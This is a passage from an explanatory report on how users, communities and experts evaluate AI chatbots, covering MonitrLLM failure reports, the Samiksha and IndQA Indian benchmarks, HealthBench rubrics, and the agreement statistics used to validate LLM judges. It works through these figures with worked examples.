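All the interviewees worked in the United States, most of them at large companies, and all had already tried to involve users. If people this interested have trouble using the reports, less interested companies may use even fewer of them.

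### Satisfied users and failed tasks

Companies often ask users to rate a chatbot's answer, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating doesn't record what the user was trying to do or whether they succeeded. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that collects this information along with the conversation. Users paste in a link to a ChatGPT conversation, describe its purpose and outcome, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

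In a two-week pilot, 26 university students submitted 206 reports. The researchers analysed 194, leaving out those whose conversations they could no longer open. Two researchers read each student's account before reading the conversation. They counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating suggested that it had not met the student's goal.

Students' average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 45 conversations had failed, a rate the paper reports as 23.1%. Both can be true because students were often fairly satisfied with failed conversations, which they rated 3.02 on average, compared with 4.54 for the others.

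| What went wrong | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied, but the cause was unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| The model got facts wrong or made them up | 7 | 3.57 |
| The model refused or couldn't do the task | 1 | 4.00 |
| The model failed to provide adequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

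Only 12 conversations (6.2% of the total) received a rating of 1 or 2, so a company that looked only at such low ratings would have found at most 12 of the 45 failures. One student rated a conversation 4 after asking 16 follow-up questions and wrote that it was helpful but inaccurate "about 10% of the time".

This student may have found the answers useful despite the errors. An answer that is 90% right may save time for someone who can easily check facts, but a student who copies it into an essay could lose marks. Both cases count equally toward the failure rate, so a community that wanted to estimate contextual risk would also have to ask how much harm each failure caused.

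Conversations in which the student sent a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single request. Students sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in the rest. People keep writing when they haven't got what they need, so a long conversation isn't necessarily a sign of interest. One student eventually gave up on a coding problem because continuing felt like "too much work".

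The follow-up messages did not necessarily cause the failures, since hard tasks probably lead to both. Follow-ups also did not signal trouble in every kind of task. Students sent them in 69% of both writing and planning conversations, but 27% of the writing conversations failed, compared with 12% of the planning ones. A developer who used conversation length as a warning sign would need to check it separately for each kind of task.

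The failure rate also can't be applied to students' use of ChatGPT in general. Ojewale and colleagues asked for conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, whether good or bad, and encouraged students to submit at least one a day. Let *F* be the true failure rate and *k* how many times as likely a student is to report a failure as a success. The rate among reports is then

$$\frac{kF}{kF + (1-F)}$$

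If students were 2.7 times as likely to report a failed conversation as any other, a true failure rate of 10% would produce a reported rate of about 23%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they closed the window in frustration, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 37%. The pilot did not estimate this ratio, *k*. The researchers suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations to compare the two rates. This would require users' consent, since the sample could include conversations they would rather keep private.

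### Do users find different problems from experts?

The evidence supports only the claim that users can still find something new after professionals have tested a system, as they did with Twitter's cropping model, the image captions and Perspective API. These cases don't show that users are better auditors, because a second team of professionals might also have found something new. None of these studies gave users and experts the same system and the same amount of time. *Beyond Bias Detection*, which examines non-experts as auditors of government AI systems, notes that little is known about how non-experts audit.

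Users also miss things that experts could find. The MonitrLLM students could report only the errors they noticed, so an invented source that a student trusted would count as a success. A credit card applicant sees only one decision and cannot compare thousands of them as a regulator can. Even Sweeney had to search for many names to learn whether the advertisement she saw was part of a pattern.

A count of reports can also exaggerate how much users find. Thousands of people tweeted about Twitter's cropping, but most were discussing the same suspected fault. Repeated reports can show that a problem is widespread, but a company should merge them before counting how many problems users have found.

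To compare users with experts, a company could give both groups the same system for the same number of hours. People who don't know who wrote each report could then merge duplicates, try to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. The overlap would also give a rough idea of what both groups had missed. If experts find *n*₁ problems, users find *n*₂ and both find *m* of them, a standard estimate of the total is

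$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If experts find 40 problems and users find 30, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 120. Together the two groups would have found 60 different problems, leaving about 60 undiscovered. The method assumes that the problems one group finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other group. But both groups will tend to notice the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher.

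## What happens when a community builds the benchmark?

The students and Twitter users in the last section reported failures after running into them. A community can also work out beforehand what it wants from a model by writing the test questions, describing a good answer and grading the replies. Samiksha, a project in India, has tried all three.

Three organisations run Samiksha: Karya, which pays people in low-income communities for digital work; the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public involvement in AI; and Microsoft Research India. Microsoft and Karya had collected 90,000 human ratings of 29 models in an earlier project, Pariksha. Samiksha began with a pilot on health questions between June and August 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, and *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) reports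 the full study.

| | Pilot | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Health | Health, law, education and finance |
| Civil-society organisations | 5 | 14 |
| Languages | 3 | 11 |
| Questions in the test | 810 | 23,785 |
| Models | 3 | 17, of which people graded 14 |

Fifteen workers wrote the pilot's questions and 23 graded the answers; 12 did both. In the full study, native speakers made about 150,000 assessments.

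### Writing the questions

The researchers first interviewed civil-society organisations, meaning charities and similar groups that work directly with the public. Half of the 14 in the full study had already launched their own chatbots. The organisations described what people ask, how they phrase it and what a good reply looks like.

The organisations did not always agree. In the pilot, one favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic, replies that sent people to a nearby clinic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Organisations also reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. The researchers turned these interviews into a list of topics and a set of grading criteria.

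Paid native speakers then wrote questions on each topic. Coordinators asked them to draw on their own lives and avoid exam-like questions. Language experts rejected questions that were too generic. One Kannada question comes from someone with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking medication and wants to control the disease without it. A Marathi speaker asks how to choose between computing and the medical career their family wants.

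The workers' questions are realistic, but the workers made them up for the test. The examples in the instructions also influenced what they wrote. After seeing one about snakebite, several pilot workers asked about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues also had real messages sent to a health chatbot, and workers adapted 260 of them into each language. But many, such as "Tell me about implants", made little sense outside the original conversation, so the researchers left them out of the grading.

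Every topic got roughly the same number of questions, and most of the pilot's questions were less urgent than those people bring to a health service. Like Kaleidoscope's example sets, the questions don't reflect how common each kind is, so an organisation would need to weight the results by how often its own users ask each kind.

### Scoring the answers

Workers graded each reply on four measures. The researchers did not write reference answers, because many of the questions have no single right answer.

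| Measure | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No problems | One problem, such as a missing detail | Two or more problems |
| Language | No problems | One problem, such as bad grammar | Two or more problems |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check it |
| Local knowledge | Complete understanding of the local context | Partial understanding | No understanding |

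The overall score is the average:

$$S = \frac{\text{content} + \text{language} + \text{trust} + \text{local knowledge}}{4}$$

Workers can decline to judge local knowledge if they think nobody locally would ask the question, and the researchers record this as −1. Anyone reusing the formula should leave those cases out, because including the −1 would lower the average of three perfect scores to 2.

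Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with 2.68. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last of the 14 models, 0.25 lower. The average score was 2.57, with a standard deviation of 0.06, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average.

The gap between first and last is therefore about four standard deviations, which is large compared with the usual difference between models. The gap is smaller in practical terms, since a drop of 0.25 in the average means losing one more point per answer on one of the four measures, for example for an extra fault in the wording.

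Each model received at least about 1,000 ratings, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But neighbouring models in the ranking are only about 0.02 apart on average, so their exact order means little. When two workers graded the same answers, their ratings produced the same top three, but they agreed less about the models in the middle.

The choice of model mattered much more in some languages than in others. The best and worst models were 0.17 apart in Kannada and 0.73 apart in Assamese. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is no longer much help in choosing one.

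### First, second and last place

Workers also compared answers in pairs and picked the better one. GPT-5 did far better in these comparisons than when workers graded single answers. Four language models then graded the same kinds of answers, using the workers' criteria for single answers and a broader set for pairs.

| Who judged, and how | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| People, one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last |
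| People, two answers side by side | Gemma-3-27B | Second |
| LLM judges, one answer at a time | GPT-5 | First |
| LLM judges, two answers side by side | GPT-5 | First |

Bhat and colleagues call the difference between the first and third rows the "GPT-5 paradox", and conclude that LLM judges can't replace people. The researchers found that GPT-5's answers were wordy, full of jargon and gave little advice that someone in India could act on. An LLM judge may rate such an answer as thorough.

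The paradox also partly reflects how the researchers asked the question. In side-by-side comparisons, people and LLM judges nearly agreed about GPT-5. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a checklist of faults penalises a long answer for each flaw, while someone choosing between two answers may forgive the flaws if the long one is more useful.

People's scores are also hard to reconcile with their comparisons. The average score of 2.57 out of 3 looks high, but workers said both answers were bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%. Evidently, an answer can avoid most of the listed faults and still leave people unsatisfied.

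Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.27 between people and LLM judges. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If this figure compares the overall ranks of the 14 models, people and LLM judges ordered about 58 of the 91 pairs the same way. GPT-5 is in 13 of the other 33 pairs, and without it tau would be about 0.49.

The pilot found weak agreement on individual answers too. The correlation between human and LLM scores was about 0.13, while the two LLM judges correlated with each other at about 0.40. The judges gave nearly every answer high marks, and people's marks varied much more. Some of that variation may come from workers disagreeing with one another, so the low correlation doesn't measure the judges' mistakes alone.

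Bhat and colleagues added examples of human ratings to two judges' instructions to bring their ratings closer to people's. Agreement with people (tau) rose by 80% for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth in its ranking. The other judge, Qwen3, had agreed with people better to begin with and improved only slightly. The examples came from the same benchmark and matched each new answer in language and subject, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

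Some low marks also reflect the test setup, because the researchers didn't tell the models where the user lived. Several answers to Bengali questions assumed the user was in Bangladesh, and one recommended Bangladeshi payment apps for an Indian electricity bill. A company could fix part of this by telling its chatbot which country it serves. Bhat and colleagues say a good model would ask for the user's location if it wasn't given.

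### What experts noticed

The researchers also held workshops with 11 experts from six civil-society organisations. Health experts objected to answers that offered yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor about an urgent problem. They warned that people afraid of a diagnosis might try the remedy and put off the visit. A worker could easily give such an answer full marks for being complete and suited to local habits.

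Finance experts said that many replies assumed people had access to a bank and understood financial terms, whereas low-income women in rural areas often borrow informally. An education expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said that models kept recommending technology courses, though many young people there hope to move to a bigger city to train in beauty and spa work. Someone from another state might have seen nothing wrong with that advice.

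There was no workshop on law, and most of the discussion concerned answers in English. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* says that experts reviewed a representative sample of community ratings and confirmed that the ratings matched expert judgement. Bhat and colleagues describe a more limited review, in which experts rated a small set of selected answers before a discussion. They report no figure for agreement between experts and workers.

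### What can a trust score show?

In the pilot, workers rated whether an answer seemed accurate, using only their general knowledge. They told the researchers this was difficult, so in the full study the researchers asked workers whether they would trust the answer.

People can answer that question about themselves, and their answers suggest how many people might act on a reply without checking it. But those answers don't show whether the reply is correct, and the most dangerous replies are both wrong and convincing.

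Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 medical questions, get 10 wrong and win complete trust for 60 answers.

| | Correct answers fully trusted | Wrong answers fully trusted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| Chatbot B | 59 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 60 |

If their other ratings also match, the chatbots get equal trust scores, but A's users are six times as likely to rely on a wrong answer. To tell the chatbots apart, a doctor would have to check the answers that the workers rated.

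The scale also treats complete trust as the best result. For a question about drug doses or a court case, "I would trust it, but only after checking" is often the wiser response, but it lowers the model's score by a point. Gemma's legal answers regularly included advice to consult a lawyer before acting on them. A worker who intended to follow that advice would have to give Gemma a lower trust score.

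Among answers that scored well for language and content, legal ones had the lowest trust scores. Bhat and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggled to give credible legal advice people could act on. It could equally mean that workers were sensibly cautious about the law.

Averaging makes distrust easy to miss. An answer that a worker would not rely on without an expert still scores 2.5 if it gets full marks for everything except trust, which is higher than GPT-5's average of about 2.43. For medical and legal uses, it would be safer to report trust separately and to fail any answer that an expert finds dangerous, whatever its other scores.

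Checking facts isn't enough either. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman whose husband sometimes hits her. She asks, in mixed Hindi and English, how she can stay safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing a section of the domestic violence law and telling her to complain to an official or apply to a magistrate. The project considers this technically correct but no help with her dilemma. A better reply, based on local experience, would mention a confidential helpline and explain that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail.

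### Factory workers and invited experts

Samiksha's workers graded general-purpose models that they might use one day, but people who test a workplace system may already depend on it. In *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues studied participatory benchmarking of an AI assistant in manufacturing, in which its users contributed their knowledge of the work to its evaluation. They conclude that this gives a more accurate picture of how the assistant performs in practice and helps its developers improve it.

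A factory has some advantages over a national project because it has one set of tasks and its workers can often see whether the advice worked. But its test may be of little use to another factory, and employees may hesitate to criticise a tool their manager chose.

OpenAI's IndQA tests knowledge and reasoning about Indian culture and everyday life. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts helped create its 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts included a chess grandmaster, a Telugu screenwriter and a professor who studies temples in Odisha. For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric listing criteria and the points each is worth. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the share of available points the reply earns.

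| | Samiksha | IndQA |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | Paid native speakers | Invited experts |
| Kind of question | Everyday requests for information and advice | Difficult questions that most of the OpenAI models tried had failed |
| Standard for a good answer | The same four measures throughout | A separate rubric for each question |
| Who grades | Native speakers, with LLM judges for comparison | A language model |

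IndQA can catch a factual error that a Samiksha worker would miss, if the expert's rubric covers it. But because OpenAI chose questions that models had answered badly, IndQA, like AdaTest, can't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

This filter also makes it unfair to compare different companies' models. Suppose two equally good models each fail 20% of the questions, independently of each other. If a developer keeps only the questions the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second 80%. OpenAI's filter is less extreme because it used several models, but the company acknowledges that the filter could put its own models at a disadvantage.

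OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, since each language has different questions. The same caution applies to Samiksha, where graders may also have been stricter in some languages.

### Pay, cost and reach

Pilot workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each response evaluation. Someone who wrote 50 questions made about 500 rupees, or roughly $6. Bhat and colleagues say that Karya pays well above India's minimum wage, but confirming this from piece rates requires knowing how long each task took.

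At the pilot's rates, 23,785 questions and 150,000 assessments would cost about 3.2 million rupees, or around $36,000. The estimate is rough because the full study may have paid different rates. It also excludes coordinators, translators, language experts, researchers and computing, which could easily cost more than the workers' pay. A local charity could more easily afford a few hundred questions than the staff to organise them.

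The civil-society organisations received nothing for their interviews in either study. Hamna and colleagues planned to develop a way of paying them as the project grew. Until then, organisations with little spare time will find it hardest to take part, and these may be the ones that serve the poorest people.

Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports that 134,565 people had joined its platform by January 2026, 58.1% of them women. Karya had paid $3.2 million in wages, or about $24 per person. That average is far below the $333 to $1,500 earned by the workers the report profiles, though many of the people who joined have probably done very little work.

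The pilot reached a narrower group than Karya's membership might suggest. Its 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, 14 had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They could write about caring for an elderly parent, but not from an elderly parent's own experience. Bhat and colleagues do not give a similar breakdown for the full study, so it's unclear whether the larger group included more older people or more people with less schooling.

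### Do developers act on the results?

Developers need to know about a model's faults to fix them, but if the test questions end up in its training data, the model's score may improve without it getting better at anything else. To reduce this risk, Bhat and colleagues mostly chose models they could run themselves, without sending the questions to another company. The exception was GPT-5, which they ran through Microsoft's cloud service. Choosing models this way left Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini out of the ranking, though many people in India use them.

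IndQA avoids sending questions to a competitor, but OpenAI owns the test, runs its own models on it, and reports the results. OpenAI says its models have improved significantly on Indian languages over the past couple of years. Most of that improvement came before IndQA existed, so the benchmark can't have caused it.

There is more evidence of interest in Samiksha's approach than of its effects. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests for subjects such as farming and law. It plans to make the tests public and said the work "will inform" future models. It had already improved its models in Indian languages through better training data, an effort it began six months before the announcement.

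The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that evaluations on its wider platform influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but does not name a model or describe a change. The organisation lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners, which gives it access to developers but also a reason to describe their response favourably. The organisation also hopes Samiksha will inform decisions in 2026 about which models Indian public bodies buy. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* reports that India's technology minister announced a commitment on testing AI in more languages and local uses at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

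None of these accounts identifies a model that a developer changed because of Samiksha. A developer could provide evidence of such a change by publishing the changes, then having people from the same communities write new questions and grade the old and new versions' answers without knowing which version wrote them.

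## Can expert judgement be written down and automated?

Samiksha relied on native speakers to grade answers, and someone has to pay for more grading whenever a new model comes out. A cheaper option is for experts to write down how they judge an answer, as a rubric for an LLM judge. They or other experts then use the rubric to label some real answers, and engineers adjust the judge until its labels resemble the experts' labels. After that, the judge grades new answers without the experts.

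Each step in turning expert judgement into an automated score can lose information. Experts may not think to write down things they would notice in practice. When two experts label the same answer differently, the team usually keeps only one label. The automated judge may apply a criterion differently from the people who wrote it. The final score combines many labels into one number, so it doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

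### Writing the criteria

People often change their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. The study asked nine people who build software with language models to check a model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several automatic checks for each one and kept the check that best matched the participant's own grades.

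Two participants began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough if most were. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted their criteria or wanted to add new ones. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants had a rule against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the # symbol and so suited only the participant who wanted Nike listed.

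The participants were all developers and had at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show how much doctors or lawyers would change their criteria. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have led to fixed criteria, because participants were adapting theirs to the model's outputs. A team that switches models may therefore have to revise its rubric.

Letting people choose the criteria helped in one of the study's two technical tests. On product descriptions, checks based on their criteria caught 73% of bad outputs, compared with 49% for a fully automatic tool. Both methods wrongly rejected 39% of good outputs. On information extracted from medical calls, both caught only 33% of bad outputs.

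Experts may also contribute less than a team planned. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The first author spent 12 weeks with the team. The developers drafted criteria from online advice but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, who revised the draft and compared the judge's scores with their own opinions.

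The experts made the wording of the criteria more descriptive but changed little else. They could not see during the session how an edit affected the judge's scores, and some found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. When the developers later asked experts to grade whole conversations, the task proved too tedious. The developers took over the grading, because they thought they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria, and also used an LLM judge. So the chatbot had to meet the developers' understanding of the experts' standard, and the study gives no figure for how closely that understanding matched the experts' own judgement.

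The developers also treated a criterion as less important if nearly every answer met it, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. This is reasonable when choosing between models, but a safety criterion that both meet is still worth keeping in case a later version fails it.

Some experts had reservations about taking part. One, who had typed practice conversations to help train the chatbot, described "giving it all my tips and tricks". Experts said they would have been less comfortable doing this for a commercial company. This was one team at one university, so other projects may keep their experts involved for longer.

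### Measuring agreement

The share of answers on which a judge and an expert agree can be misleading when most answers are acceptable. Suppose experts consider 90 of 100 answers acceptable and 10 bad. Three imaginary judges each agree with them on 90 answers:

| Judge | Acceptable answers passed | Bad answers caught | Agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
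| Lenient | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Careful | 82 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For any one label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of answers that both the judge and the experts give that label, *FP* the number that only the judge does, and *FN* the number that only the experts do. The lenient judge's F1 is 0.95 for "acceptable" and 0.29 for "bad", an average of 0.62.

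Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. The lenient judge passes 96 answers, so *p_e* is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.868, which makes kappa 0.24. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

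### Doctors' rubrics for health advice

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of health advice built with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. As in IndQA, an answer's score is the share of the available points it earns.

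*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that criteria can also carry negative points for things an answer should not do. A later revision of *MEDIC* (2024) includes the judge's instructions, which are to consider one criterion at a time and decide whether the answer meets it. An answer must meet every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example that follows a phrase such as "for example".

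This scoring lets strengths make up for serious faults. Suppose a rubric offers 20 positive points and deducts 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that earns all 20 points but recommends the dose would score 60%, even though following it could kill the patient. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a test for Chinese clinical practice that sets a threshold instead of letting good points offset bad ones. It also notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China.

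Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired an answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance, because physicians decided that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people assigning labels at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement would be only about 0.36 if every case had exactly two physicians, as 94% did.

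The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.71 against the physicians' labels. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But this check used only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it doesn't directly show how well the judge handles the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

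Missing information may explain some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant details, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13% of cases in which the details were clear but medicine had no settled answer. Someone writing a test could reduce disagreement by stating, for example, the patient's age and current medicines. Most of the disagreement would remain, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell slips from lasting differences of opinion.

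### Current scores on health tests

Strong models now get similar scores on the original HealthBench, so *InclusionMed* (2026) left it out of an index of medical AI. The index kept HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test of how well models help clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the test's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties.

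OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers, with unlimited time, web access and tasks matched to their specialty. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored the physicians. The scores measure how well the answers met the rubrics' criteria, so they don't show whether patients did better with the system's advice. OpenAI built both the test and the winning system, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* says can arise when a model's vendor also provides the benchmark.

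Scores on HealthBench Professional vary widely by subject. The table shows four of the ten models that ranked highest in the index, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Obstetrics and gynaecology | Psychiatry | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.0 | 70.2 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.3 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
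| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.1 | 30.0 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of 22 models in the overall index despite its low score for safety and ethics. GPT-6 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Argon in all four of these categories, but Gemini 4 Argon came first overall because the index also includes four other tests. A psychiatric clinic would learn more from the psychiatry score than from the overall ranking, though some categories may contain few cases.

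Even the detailed scores may not apply to a particular clinic. *InclusionMed* could identify a location for 338 tasks across its five tests, and 318 of those were in the United States. The index also does not include the original HealthBench, so it has no test designed mainly around patients and the public.

### When is a judge good enough to use?

Most organisations can't recruit hundreds of experts. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, for smaller teams. It is unrelated to the MIT system of the same name.

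A team starts by describing its application and uploading relevant documents. A language model then writes questions as invented users, called personas, with different backgrounds and ways of writing. By default, 70% are typical questions with answers in the documents, and the rest include unusual requests and questions outside the documents' scope. The application answers the questions, and people review some of its answers against the team's rubrics.

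For each criterion, GovTech Kaleidoscope tests three LLM judges by comparing their labels with the reviewers' labels. It then sets an automatic score by majority vote among the judges with a macro F1 above 0.5. If no judge passes, it withholds the score and prompts users to add more human review or change the rubric or judges.

This threshold is low for criteria with two labels, because a judge that guesses will have a macro F1 of about 0.5 if half of the answers are good and half are bad. With ten labelled answers, such a judge has a 38% chance of passing. If three judges guess independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one passes. More labels don't solve the problem, because the threshold is at the level of guessing. With 100 labelled answers, a guessing judge would still pass about 46% of the time.

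A higher threshold would screen out guessing much better. At 0.7, a judge that guesses would pass about 5% of the time with ten labelled examples and less than once in 10,000 with 100. With three possible labels instead of two, guessing gives a macro F1 of only about 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 is more demanding. Teams can set their own threshold. Tan and colleagues say that passing the gate doesn't prove a judge correct.

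The gate stops a judge that passes every answer, because its F1 for "bad" is zero. But the lenient judge in the earlier table would get through with a score of 0.62, although it misses eight of the ten bad answers. Tan and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges made this type of error, recognising most good answers but few bad ones. A team could add a rule that a judge must catch, say, 80% of bad answers, but would need enough bad answers to test this.

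The pilot had too few outputs reviewed by people. Eight testers used the workflow on four government applications for three weeks, including a chatbot for finance claims and another for procurement. They generated about 180 test questions, and people reviewed about 40 outputs, or roughly ten per application. Five of the six testers who completed a questionnaire said the workflow made evaluation more efficient. Most testers used only the default judge, so the pilot provides little evidence about the benefit of voting among judges.

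The software also shows reviewers a label suggested by a judge. Reviewers must choose a label themselves instead of just approving the suggestion, but seeing it may still influence them. This could raise their agreement with the judges and make the gate easier to pass. The pilot did not test for this.

Tan and colleagues studied 108 question-and-answer pairs that two people had labelled on 14 criteria. When one automated judge assessed several criteria at once, its agreement with the human labels depended heavily on the criterion. The best kappa was 0.82 for bias, 0.65 for clarity and only 0.17 for coherence.

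Giving a judge only one criterion seemed to help a little. Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for wordiness. These gains may be partly due to luck, because the researchers tried several models and instructions on the same answers and reported the best result. The single-criterion wordiness judge had an F1 of 0.81 for detecting wordy answers despite its kappa of 0.38, so F1 can be high even when chance-corrected agreement is poor.

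Judges sometimes agree poorly with annotators because the annotators disagree with each other. The two annotators' kappa was 0.67 for whether an answer was well structured, but 0.32 for whether it was specific enough. The best single-criterion judge for specificity scored 0.34, about the same. The team would have to clarify what "specific" means before it could expect a judge to do much better.

### Expert standards for political answers

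Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, puts more expert work into the standards before building an automated judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), senior experts discussed real model outputs in interviews, and a small internal group turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label answers about news and politics, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Engineers then adjusted the judges to reproduce the final labels and tested the judges on separate answers.

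| What they labelled | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against final labels (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a government controls the source | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The columns use different measures, so a higher number on the right doesn't mean that the judge outperformed the experts. For neutrality, the judge agreed with the final label on 86% of answers, and about 62% of all answers were labelled not neutral. If the judge used each label about as often as the experts did, its kappa was roughly 0.70, close to the experts' 0.72. For the type of source, the judge agreed on 79% of items. Correcting for chance can only lower that figure, so its chance-corrected agreement was below the experts' 0.83.

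The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a senior expert had already corrected some slips in the final labels. Still, the judge matched experts on neutrality about as well as the experts matched each other. It did much worse at ranking whole answers by source quality, where its correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37. A company could use the judge to flag doubtful sources but should be wary of using it to decide which answer has the best sources.

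Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics without seeing the experts' standards. For detecting bad sources, the agents' rubrics had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge built on the experts' standards. But the experts had defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents had not seen that definition. The result therefore shows that the written standards gave the judge useful information, but not that experts wrote better standards than other people would have.

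The standards also contain choices that others might reject. Under the standards, a model fails at neutrality if it refuses a user's request to argue for a political position. Someone who thinks models should not write political arguments would disagree, but a perfectly calibrated judge would still mark every such refusal as a failure.

### Reporting what the test left out

A score gives little information about situations that the test did not include. Ontology-based contextual AI evaluation (OB-CAIE) addresses this by requiring evaluators to declare the scope before testing. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar published the method on 30 September 2026 in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*. Like context specification, it begins with a description of the setting, in this case an ontology, which is a computer-checkable map of a subject's concepts and their relationships.

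Their invented example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. The work has six steps:

1. Epidemiologists, doctors and community health educators define the subject and approve the ontology.
2. Evaluation staff turn general requirements, such as "do not increase transmission risk", into specific criteria. The domain experts judge whether the tests are relevant, and the company building the chatbot approves the scope.
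3. Software generates realistic situations and rejects impossible ones, and all the experts approve the test plan.
4. Evaluators put the questions to the chatbot.
5. Domain experts record whether it passed or failed each criterion, or whether the evidence was insufficient to decide.
6. Evaluation staff write recommendations, and the domain experts approve the final report.

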